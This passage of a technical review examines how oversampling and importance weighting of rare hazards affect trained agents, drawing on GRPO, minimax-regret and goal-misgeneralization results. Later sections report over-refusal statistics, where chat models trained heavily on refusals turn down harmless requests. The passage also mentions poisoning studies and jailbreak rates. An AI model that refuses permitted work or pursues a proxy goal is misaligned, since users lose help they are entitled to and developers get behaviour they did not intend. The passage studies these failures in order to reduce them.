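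Early in training, models predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. This effect faded, and by the end the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights, even though the weight ratios spanned a 65,536-fold range. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise.

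They found the same fading in BERT, an early language model, which they trained to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four.

Some common training techniques preserved part of the effect:

| Training setup | Effect of the weights after long training |
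|---|---|
| Standard image network | None that is clear |
| With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network | None that is clear |
| With L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters | Partly remains |
| Residual network with batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network | Partly remains |
| The same residual network without batch normalization | Fades |

The L2 result probably arises because the penalty stops the scores from growing without limit, so a shift of 5.5 continues to matter. Dropout imposes no such limit. Byrd and Lipton could not explain the effect of batch normalization. They also point out that, with L2, the influence of a weight depends on the strength of the penalty. A developer who computes p̂/q exactly may therefore still not get an agent that acts as if the hazard had frequency p̂.

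A further test is closer to what a developer does when correcting for oversampling. Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one class, then reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor to compensate. The network still favoured the class with more images, so the weighting did not reverse the effect of removing images.

If an agent's network behaved like this, a developer could oversample a hazard, apply the correct weight and still get an over-cautious agent. This may be because new images change where the training examples lie, while weights only change how much each example counts. If so, adding many different hazard episodes would have a lasting effect, but the effect of repeating the same episode many times would fade, as the effect of a weight does.

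In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the main experiments with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 and three random starts. The differences between weightings disappeared by about epoch 230. L2 regularization again preserved some of the effect, but dropout did not. When one class had fewer images, weighting failed to correct the imbalance even with L2. Vo suspects that differences in the total number of training images may explain this. Vo also tried a covariate shift, but every model scored about 50% on a two-way choice, no better than guessing, so we can't conclude anything about weighting from that test.

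### Training that stops early

An agent's training may end long before the weights stop affecting the result. BERT's three or four epochs are an example, and reinforcement learning on a large model may use each episode only once or a few times. When training is that short, errors in the weights affect the result too.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early phase of training on handwritten digits. Their training set had 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. When they weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, accuracy improved evenly across all four digits, and the network could tell them all apart by about step 70.

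They explain the order with a simplified model of a network. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, learning to distinguish the rare classes takes √R times as long as learning to distinguish the common ones. That is about 3 times as long for R = 10 and 100 times as long for R = 10,000. Suitable weights reduce this ratio of learning times to at most about 1.4, however large R is. The simplified model reaches the same final state with or without weights.

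For a visible hazard, an error in the weight could therefore determine whether the agent learns to recognize it before training stops. Even the correct weight may slow this learning, which the developer oversampled hazard episodes to speed up. In the file example, it multiplies the loss on those episodes by 0.0005. These predictions are extrapolated from results on small classifiers, and nobody appears to have tested them in agents.

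Evidence from newer language models is indirect. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes reweighting, of both single examples and whole subject areas, as one of the most prominent tools for improving training data. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) compared two ways of applying weights when training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mathematics. Weighting whole sequences worked well, but weighting individual tokens (words or pieces of words) made the model struggle to learn the mathematics. So the choice of weights can affect a language model after ordinary fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't show whether the effect would fade with longer training. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, since *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) cites earlier work in which larger models responded less to weights.

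### Training data that depend on the agent

Unlike these experiments, reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples for the network to separate, because the agent produces new episodes as it trains. The influence of each scenario also changes as the agent improves.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by having a language model attempt each question several times and weighting the question by the share of attempts that fail. If all of them succeed, the weight is zero. Many reinforcement learning methods have a similar property because they score each attempt against the average of the others, so the model learns nothing from the comparison when every attempt earns the same score.

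Suppose an agent attempts each scenario eight times and handles a visible hazard correctly 99% of the time. All eight attempts will succeed about 92% of the time, and the scenario will then have no effect on training, whatever its importance weight. So a wrong weight probably matters less once the agent has mastered a visible hazard, though for a different reason than in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

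### Hidden hazards keep the weights relevant

If two folders look exactly alike and somebody needs only one of them, no boundary can put both on the correct side. A higher score reduces the loss on one and increases it on the other, so training can't keep lowering the loss by scaling up the scores. Suppose hazards make up a weighted share f of such folders, and the classifier gives them all a hazard probability of π. The average loss is

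−f · ln π − (1 − f) · ln(1 − π)

This is smallest when π equals f. Changing the weights changes f, and more training doesn't remove the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved the general version for linear classifiers. They split the data into a part the classifier can separate and a part it can't, and showed that the weights determine the solution on the second part however long training lasts.

Logistic regression shows the size of the effect. It is a simple classifier that adds up evidence on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. With one clue, such as whether a folder contains a recent edit, its formula is

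log-odds of the hazard = β₀ + β₁ · x

where x is 1 if there is a recent edit and 0 if not. The intercept, β₀, is the log-odds without an edit, and the slope, β₁, is the amount that an edit adds. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe what happens when a researcher oversamples the rare outcome. The slope stays right (given enough data and a correct formula), and the intercept is too high by

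ln[ (1 − p)/p · q/(1 − q) ]

They studied wars, using 303,814 observations of pairs of countries in a given year, of which only 1,042 were at war. They advised researchers to keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then subtract this term from the intercept.

In the file example, the term is about 7.8, which is the logarithm of the factor of 2,500 used earlier to correct a classifier's odds. With the earlier figures for recent edits (in half of needed sets and 4% of unneeded ones), logistic regression would give:

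| | Trained on the 20% mix, no weights | At the true frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.04 | −9.86 |
| Slope | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Probability of the hazard without a recent edit | 11.5% | 0.005% |
| Probability of the hazard with a recent edit | 76% | 0.125% |

Both models learned the same thing about recent edits and differ only in their starting odds. If the developer weights the episodes but uses a p̂ that is ten times too high, the intercept is too high by ln 10, or about 2.3.

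King and Zeng also describe weighting by p/q as an alternative to changing the intercept. Changing the intercept is slightly more precise if the formula is correct, while weighting can do better if the formula is wrong and the sample is large.

A large network can get around the limit if it finds a detail that distinguishes folders with the same clues. In another test, Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the cat and dog images the wrong label. This made perfect prediction of new labels impossible, but each photograph was unique, so the network could memorize the wrong labels, and the weights still had little lasting effect. An agent that trains repeatedly on the same few hundred hazard episodes might likewise memorize which folder names lead to the penalty, which would not help it with new users. Fresh episodes and few passes make memorization less likely, so the logistic regression result is probably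 a better guide for an agent trained that way. Applying King and Zeng's result to large networks is an inference, since it covers only logistic regression.

### Skills that compete for capacity

Even when every hazard is visible, the weights can matter if the model is too simple to separate the classes. In one of Vo's tests, the two classes formed interlocking crescents, which a straight line cannot separate. After 10,000 epochs, the position of the logistic regression boundary still depended on the weights. A small neural network, whose boundary can curve, separated the classes completely whatever the weights were.

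An agent with too little capacity may have to give up a whole skill. Suppose every needed folder has a "do not delete" note, and a small model can learn either to notice these notes or to do something ordinary, such as find the largest files, but not both. The ordinary skill saves 0.5 on each task without a hazard.

At the true frequency, a model that ignores the notes does best by always deleting, with an average loss of 0.1. Noticing the notes would remove nearly all of that loss, but the ordinary skill reduces loss by 0.5, so the model should learn the ordinary skill. On the unweighted 20% mix, a model that ignores the notes does best by always asking, with a loss of 1. Noticing the notes reduces this by 0.8, to 0.2, while the ordinary skill now reduces loss by only 0.4, so training favours noticing the notes. The resulting agent is worse by about 0.4 per task in real use. The switch happens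 at an assumed frequency of about 1 in 2,000, only five times the true frequency. A model with room for both skills would learn both at any of these frequencies if trained for long enough.

Large language models probably have room for distinctions as simple as these. But if training is short, skills may compete for training steps in much the same way as they compete for capacity in a small model. An error in the weights should therefore do least harm when the hazard is easy to recognize and the model has capacity and training time to spare. It should do most harm when dangerous and safe situations look alike, or when learning one skill comes at the expense of another. The evidence for each part differs:

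| Situation | Effect of a wrong weight | What supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Visible hazard, spare capacity, long training | Fades | Proofs for linear classifiers and some networks, and experiments on image and text classifiers; inferred for agents |
| Visible hazard, spare capacity, short training | Changes how soon the model learns to recognize the hazard | Experiments on small classifiers; inferred for agents |
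| Too little capacity for every skill | Changes which errors remain | Theory and experiments on simple models; inferred for agents |
| Hidden hazard | Shifts the starting odds, however long training lasts | Proofs for linear classifiers; inferred for large networks that cannot memorize the episodes |

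## How rare can a hazard be in training before the agent fails to learn it?

An agent learns only from the hazards it meets in training, however accurately the developer weights them. Suppose a developer knows that the hazard in the file example occurs in exactly 1 of 10,000 tasks and trains the agent on 32,000 episodes at that frequency. The hazard would appear about 3 times on average, and there is a 4% chance that it would never appear. If it were included in 5% of training episodes instead, it would appear about 1,600 times.

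When a hazard takes several forms, the agent sees even fewer examples of each. Suppose people show that they need files in ten equally common ways, such as a note in the folder, a lock on a file or a link from a current report. At the true frequency, the agent would on average see only about three of the ten. At 5%, it would see each one about 160 times. The true frequency of a hazard can therefore be too low to use in training.

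### Noise in the learning signal

Each episode in a training batch yields a proposed change to the model's parameters, called a gradient, and training moves the parameters in the average direction. Liu and Feng analyse this average when only rare episodes carry information. They assume that the gradients from ordinary episodes cancel out over time, although single ones can be large. They compare an average over all episodes with one that sets the gradient of every ordinary episode to zero. Both averages are correct in the long run, but the first contains the noise from ordinary episodes.

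Let ρ be the share of hazard episodes. If gradients from ordinary and hazard episodes are about the same size, the variance of the first average is at least 1/ρ times that of the second. When 1 in 10,000 episodes contains the hazard, the variance is at least 10,000 times as large, and the typical error is at least 100 times as large. Liu and Feng consider the equal-size assumption reasonable early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. Agent training usually starts from a capable language model, so the variance ratio may be smaller for agents.

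Rare hazards give an unsteady signal even without that noise. Suppose ordinary episodes contribute exactly nothing and every hazard episode contributes the same gradient. In a batch of n episodes with training share q, the ratio of the average signal to its typical fluctuation is

√( n · q / (1 − q) )

For a batch of 1,000 episodes, this is about 0.3 at the true hazard frequency of 1 in 10,000 and about 7 at a frequency of 5%. Reaching 7 at the true frequency would take a batch of more than 500,000 episodes.

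Liu and Feng's first suggestion is to train only on the informative episodes, but they warn that crashes alone are not enough. A self-driving car also needs near misses in which it avoided a crash, because the gradient depends on both penalties and rewards. Likewise, the file agent needs both hazard episodes in which it asked and ones in which it deleted.

### Learning from differences between attempts

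Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, depends directly on such contrasts. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. When every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, which is why such groups have no effect. For an agent that errs with probability e and makes G attempts, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as

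(1 − e)^G + e^G

For eight attempts and a 1% error rate, this gives the earlier figure of 92%, so only about one hazard group in 13 contains an error for the agent to learn from.

Grouping also reduces the number of different tasks to 4,000, because the 32,000 episodes include eight attempts at each. At the true frequency, there is a 67% chance that none of them contains the hazard. The table gives the expected number of hazard groups with both right and wrong attempts.

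| Agent's error rate on the hazard | Hazard groups with mixed results | Expected number at 1 in 10,000 | Expected number at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.4 | 198 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.2 | 114 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.03 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.003 | 1.6 |

An agent that almost always errs has the same problem. If all eight attempts delete needed files, all eight receive the penalty of 1,000, and the advantages are zero. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed, though some of that correlation may reflect that weaker models fail more often. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the signal is greatest when half the attempts succeed, so a developer may first have to teach the agent to ask at least sometimes.

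When one attempt out of eight goes wrong, its advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, while each of the others gets about +0.4. This follows from a formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), which describes the weight on a single attempt that differs from the rest as disproportionately high. The extra weight partly makes up for the rarity of errors, but it doesn't help in groups without errors.

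The same formula also removes the effect of severity. When a group has only two possible rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale, so a penalty of 1,000 for deleting has the same effect as a penalty of 2. Training still pushes the agent in the right direction if the hazard is visible, but if it is hidden, training pushes the agent towards deleting whenever fewer than half of the groups contain the hazard, even though the correct threshold is 1 in 1,000. With hazards in 20% of groups and no weighting, an agent without clues would learn to ask if trained on the average loss, but to delete under this form of GRPO. The developer could restore the severity by giving hazard groups a weight of 999. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a form that avoids the problem because its advantages still grow with the spread of the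 rewards.

Researchers have proposed several remedies for groups with identical results. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and draws new tasks in their place. This changes the mix of tasks the agent learns from. Suppose hazards make up 5% of tasks, the agent errs on 1% of hazard attempts, and it succeeds at ordinary tasks half the time. Hazards then make up only about 0.4% of the remaining groups. Another remedy is to score individual steps as well as final results, as *TRCA* (2026) does for agents on long tasks. Adding invented failures to an all-correct group also produces advantages, but *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) warns that larger advantages do not lead to better performance.

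A developer can also predict which episodes are likely to end in failure before running them in full. In *CoachNet*, Amirloo Abolfathi, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to predict from the first five states of an episode whether a simulated walking robot would fail. The sampler stopped most episodes that looked easy and continued those that looked hard. The researchers report higher average rewards and fewer failures from the same number of samples. They gradually returned to ordinary sampling towards the end of training to limit bias in the mix of episodes. However, the method can select a hazard only if it occurs during sampling and can be detected from the first few steps of the episode.

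### When a wrong goal scores almost as well

Besides lacking examples or contrasts, an agent may learn something simpler that works nearly as well in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its developer intended. The standard example in the paper is a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

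Going to the corner is a proxy goal, meaning it leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most training scenarios (which the paper calls levels). A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal.

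In the file example, the true goal is to free up space without destroying anything that somebody needs, and a proxy goal is simply to free up space. Suppose every needed folder contains a "do not delete" note, so that the hazard is visible. Only the folders with notes distinguish the two goals. The difference shows in the regret, measured here against the best possible result for each kind of folder:

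| Policy | Regret when there is a note | Regret when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 999 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0 | 1 |
| Ask only when there is a note | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the last row is the best, but real training may stop at one that is only nearly optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming only that the policy's average return is within a tolerance, ε, of the best possible.

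Their first theorem covers training on a fixed mix of levels. It assumes that returns are between 0 and 1, and that C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a share β of use, with all other levels non-distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, training may produce a policy that, in use, is best for the proxy goal but falls short of the best return under the true goal by more than βC.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, because returns cannot differ by more than 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance. In use, it loses more than C on a share β of levels. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

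The same arithmetic gives a rough minimum for the training share. A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level falls short by more than αC on average, so it falls outside the tolerance ε once α is at least ε/C. Suppose training brings the file agent to within 0.5 of the lowest average loss. Ignoring a note adds 999 to the loss, so to rule out a policy that ignores notes, the share of folders with notes must be at least 0.5/999, or about 1 in 2,000. At the true frequency of 1 in 10,000, ignoring the notes adds only 0.1 to the average loss, which is within the tolerance, whereas it adds about 50 when 5% of folders have notes.

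If notes are as rare in use as in training, ignoring them adds only 0.1 to the average loss per task, as it did in training. The agent's average loss is still 1,000 times that of an agent that asks whenever it sees a note.

Correct importance weights would remove the protection from oversampling, because ignoring the notes would again add only 0.1 to the average. The developer can leave out the weights for visible hazards, because they don't change the best policy there, but hidden hazards still need the weights or a later correction.

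### A guarantee that does not use frequencies

The second theorem is about a different training objective, minimax expected regret. A sampler chooses the mix of levels on which the current policy has the highest average regret, and the goal of training is to find the policy for which this maximum is lowest. If an agent always deleted, the sampler would present only folders with notes, and the regret would be 999 per task.

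Suppose training ends with a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. Then its average return is within ε of the best possible under any mix of the levels that the sampler can choose, including the mix in use. The proof has two steps:

1. A policy that can observe the level can do the best thing in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε on every mix.
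2. For such policies, average regret on a mix equals the shortfall from the best average return on that mix. The shortfall in use is therefore at most ε too.

Neither α nor β appears in the argument. For the file agent with a tolerance of 0.5, the guarantee limits the chance of deleting a folder with a note to about 0.05%, however rare notes are. It still allows the agent to ask needlessly in up to half of harmless tasks. If the sampler finds a mix that is only close to the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion. Conversely, any policy that is within ε of the best on every possible mix must be an approximate minimax-regret policy.

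### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three small maze worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

The first method, domain randomization, drew levels from the fixed mix. It failed when distinguishing levels were too rare:

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Share that the fixed mix needed |
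|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

In the first two worlds, agents trained below these shares could still solve ordinary mazes, but they went to the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere, so they had learned to navigate without learning to seek the cheese. In Keys and Chests, training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was useful. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agents wasted time collecting keys they could not use.

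The other two methods sought out levels with high regret. One, a form of the prioritized level replay used in the fruit task, kept the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trained only on those. The other, ACCEL, also made altered copies of the levels it had trained on, such as by adding a wall or moving the mouse. In most tests, both methods greatly increased the share of distinguishing levels and avoided the proxy goal at shares where the fixed mix had failed. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-seeking method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares.

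The theorem guarantees success at any share, but in practice most of the methods also failed below some share. A sampler cannot keep a level it never draws, and the alterations in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a separate test where ACCEL could place the cheese anywhere, the agents it trained avoided the proxy goal even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. Some successful agents still had blind spots, such as positions in the maze where they failed to find the cheese.

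### When the estimate of regret is wrong

Computing regret requires knowing the best possible result in a level, which may be unknown for real tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it in two ways. One was to solve each maze exactly with a separate algorithm. The other was to use the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level, which works without special knowledge of the task.

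The second estimate failed badly in Keys and Chests. In levels with few chests, the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so its best past result was below the best possible return. This made the estimated regret too low, and the sampler did not select the levels that the agent most needed. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than the fixed mix. With exact solutions, ACCEL succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero.

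A sampler would underestimate regret in the same way for an agent that has always deleted folders with notes. The agent's best past result and its current result in such a folder are both a penalty of 1,000, so the estimated regret is zero. A developer who knows that the agent could have asked can instead compare its current result with the penalty of 1 for asking.

The theory also assumes that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. If the grader counts a bad deletion as a success, the measured regret is zero, and neither sampling by regret nor raising the hazard's share will correct the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

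Their main guarantee also depends on the agent observing which level it is in. When the hazard is hidden, every policy has some regret, because deleting has a regret of 999 if somebody needs the files and asking has a regret of 1 if nobody does. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by asking 99.9% of the time, whatever the hazard's true frequency. In real use, its average loss is then about 1, compared with 0.1 for always deleting. The paper's guarantee for unobserved levels allows this gap of 0.9, so a developer who uses minimax regret still has to estimate the frequency of a hidden hazard.

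### Training at natural frequencies

Training at natural frequencies does not always produce a dangerous agent. In *Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments*, Arief, Timmerman and colleagues (2024) trained simulated cars to cross junctions among drivers of varying aggressiveness. One car trained with the mix of driver behaviour recorded at a real junction. Two others trained with an even spread from aggressive to cautious, one with importance weights and one without. For a fourth, the researchers repeatedly searched for driver behaviour that made the car fail, added it to the mix and weighted the episodes.

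| Training mix | Intersections: success / collision / timeout | Roundabouts: success / collision / timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 82% / 8% / 10% | 80% / 3% / 16% |
| Even, unweighted | 75% / 23% / 1% | 79% / 15% / 5% |
| Even, weighted | 85% / 13% / 2% | 75% / 18% / 7% |
| Search for failures, weighted, three rounds | 93% / 3% / 3% | 82% / 8% / 8% |

The car trained on the natural mix failed mostly by taking too long, and it had the fewest collisions at roundabouts. Searching for failures gave better results at intersections, but only after further rounds of training. After the first round, the success rate there was 83%, about the same as with the natural mix. Results varied widely around these averages. Aggressive drivers were probably common enough in the recordings for the car to learn from them, so the experiment provides little evidence about hazards as rare as 1 in 10,000.

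### A minimum share or a minimum count

Training for longer is enough if an agent must see a hazard a minimum number of times, but the developer has to change the training mix if the hazard must make up a minimum share of it. The clearest evidence from language models suggests that the number matters more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters needed about the same number of rare examples to learn an unusual response, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much other data as the smallest. The number also mattered more than the share when they fine-tuned existing models.

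The maze experiments suggest that the share of distinguishing mazes matters too. In two of the worlds, the fixed-mix agents trained for 200 million steps, enough for roughly 1.5 million mazes at 128 steps each. At a 1% share, about 15,000 of those mazes were distinguishing, yet the agent in Cheese in the Corner still learned the wrong goal. Much longer training on the fixed mix made the agent in Cheese on a Dish only slightly more robust.

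Competition from common examples may be one reason for the difference. Every ordinary maze rewards the mouse for going to the corner, so most of its training reinforces the shortcut. The language models learned to respond to a distinctive cue that appeared nowhere else in their data, so the other examples did little to counteract the response. They were also given written examples of the response, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning has to try the right action before training can reward it. A file agent that must recognize a standard note may therefore need only a minimum number of examples, while one that must give up a habit of deleting probably also needs those examples to make up a minimum share of its training.

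The minimum share of hazard episodes in training depends on the task, the learner and the training method, not on how often the hazard occurs in use. The developer can look for this minimum by training agents with different shares and testing each one on hazard episodes alone. If an agent makes no errors in these tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its error rate.

The deployment frequency matters only for deciding what error rate is acceptable. If the file agent ignores 1% of notes, the average loss is 0.001 per task at the true frequency and 0.01 if notes are ten times as common. Both are small compared with the loss of 1 from an unnecessary question, so even a tenfold error in the estimated frequency would hardly change how much hazard training the agent needs.

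## What happens to useful behaviour when hazards fill much of the training mix?

Adding hazard episodes to training reduces the share of ordinary tasks. In several experiments, models that trained mostly on hazards began to turn down harmless work. In theory, a smaller share of ordinary tasks does no harm if the hazard is visible, because the best action is then the same whatever the mix, but training doesn't always arrive at the best policy.

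Most of these experiments used chat models, for which the hazard is a harmful request and the cautious action is to refuse. Refusing a harmless request, usually because it looks harmful, is called over-refusal. It is a form of over-caution, like asking the user about scratch files. The models learned mainly by supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to reproduce example answers. The researchers varied the training share, the kind of example or the training method. None of them estimated how often hazards occur in use or weighted their examples by such an estimate, so their results are not direct evidence about the effects of errors in p̂.

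### Diluting refusals with ordinary requests

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report the most direct test of the training share in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. They taught a small Portuguese-language model (1.72 billion parameters) to refuse harmful requests. In one version they greatly increased the number of refusals but kept general examples at 200, so general examples fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

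They then varied only the amount of general data, keeping the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with benign requests in every mix. They tested each model on 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests.

| General data in the mix | Refusals in the mix | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 |
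| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The drop from 11 wrongful refusals to 2 is unlikely to be chance, since a gap that large would arise by luck only about 1% of the time. The rise from 2 to 4 could easily be luck. Each mix also had only one training run, and the mixes with more general data were larger, so those models trained for longer. In larger tests, which give firmer figures, the version that Menezes and colleagues finally chose, with 48% general data, refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

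A change in starting odds may not fully explain the scan. The ratio of refusals to all other examples was about 3 to 1 in the 10% mix and about 1 to 1.4 in the 50% mix, so the odds of a refusal fell by a factor of about 4. By the same arithmetic as in the file example, this should change the answer only for requests whose evidence falls within a fourfold range. Yet there were 9 fewer wrongful refusals across the 34 test requests. Either about a quarter of the test requests fell within that range, or the extra general data also helped the model in some other way, such as by teaching it to tell the two kinds of request apart.

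Results from earlier versions of the model suggest that the kind of harmless example matters too. The researchers raised the number of examples of helping with benign requests from 145 to 280, partly by repeating examples of people in a crisis, while general data stayed at about 48% of the mix. Over-refusals fell from 8 of 34 requests to 4. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it agrees with results from larger experiments.

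### Losing abilities that have nothing to do with refusing

General data also protect a model's other abilities. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 safety examples mixed with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, so the safety share ranged from 50% down to about 17%. With more general data, the models kept more of their general ability but became easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests).

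In a manual inspection of answers, models trained on safety data alone often refused benign instructions, though the rate of over-refusal was not measured. The table compares these models with others that also trained on 12,000 general examples, so that safety data made up 25% of their training mix.

| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Exam questions (MMLU) | Conversation score, out of 10 |
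|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before safety training | 18.3% | 54.5% | 7.43 |
| Safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 6.06 |
| Safety and general data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 7.10 |
| Safety data only, with LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 7.31 |
| Qwen before safety training | 40.1% | 70.4% | 7.65 |
| Safety data only | 0.05% | 67.2% | 6.64 |
| Safety and general data | 16.3% | 68.8% | 6.80 |
| Safety data only, with LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 7.64 |

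The Llama model scored 9.3% on the exam, well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Lost knowledge alone would not push the score that far below chance, so the model was probably refusing to answer or answering in the wrong format. Qwen lost only about 3 points on the same questions after training on the same data, so the performance lost to a given share of safety data varies greatly between models.

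The effect on useful behaviour also depends on the training method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, safety data could fill 100% of the mix with almost no drop in either model's general scores. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA's changes were nearly independent of the directions in the model's parameters that contributed most to its original computation, while the changes from full training overlapped with those directions much more. They give this as the reason the model kept its abilities.

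However, Menezes and colleagues also used LoRA, and one version of their model still refused half of the harmless test requests. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Exam questions and everyday conversation seldom resemble harmful requests, so a model can keep its scores on them and still refuse a harmless question about poison. LoRA seems to protect ordinary abilities, but this doesn't show that it prevents over-refusal.

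### Harmless requests that look harmful

To teach a model where caution should stop, a developer can include requests that look dangerous but aren't, along with helpful answers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, produced such look-alikes by having language models play several roles:

1. One role rewrites a request so that it looks riskier.
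2. A safety classifier has to flag the result as unsafe or controversial.
3. A judge has to confirm that the request is harmless after all.
4. A writer answers the harmless part and avoids the risky part.

If a request fails the second or third step, the first role rewrites it. A professional annotator checked 200 of the finished requests and found 91% suitable. In the file example, a look-alike might be a folder called "final accounts" that contains only temporary copies, so deleting it is the right action.

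The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They tried safety examples alone, look-alikes alone and an even mix, using 2,400 examples each time. For comparison, they used two existing collections of safety examples, TRIDENT-Edge and TRIDENT-Core, which contain no look-alikes. The percentages are averages over several benchmarks.

| Training data | Number of examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
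|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half safety, half look-alikes | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Look-alikes only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random sample | 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% |

Replacing half of the safety examples with look-alikes halved over-refusal and raised unsafe answers by about 2 percentage points. Increasing the number of safety examples from 2,400 to 19,000 or 26,000 changed over-refusal by only about 3 points, although Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it rises when a model trains on more than about 2,000 of them. With another model, Qwen3.5-9B, over-refusal rose by 5 points in one case and 2 in the other.

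Even with the shares fixed, the choice of examples affected over-refusal. The researchers first chose requests that covered as many of a language model's safety-related features as possible, where safety-related meant more active on safety data than on general data. When they instead used a language model to identify these features, and selected another 2,400 examples in the same proportions, over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1% on the Llama model and from 15.9% to 18.8% on Qwen. A developer who controls only the safety share may therefore still see over-refusal change by more than 10 points, depending on how the examples are chosen.

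Adding look-alikes meant removing some safety examples, so the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes. Ordinary requests might also have reduced over-refusal if used instead of look-alikes, as they did in the Brazilian scan.

### An agent trained mostly on harmful tasks

Agents can face risks beyond the wording of a request. A tool may return false information, or a legitimate task may include a step that easily goes wrong. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents on 2,353 tasks that covered such cases. Of these, 2,000 (85%) were harmful, 235 (10%) were sensitive, meaning legitimate but risky to carry out, and 118 (5%) were benign.

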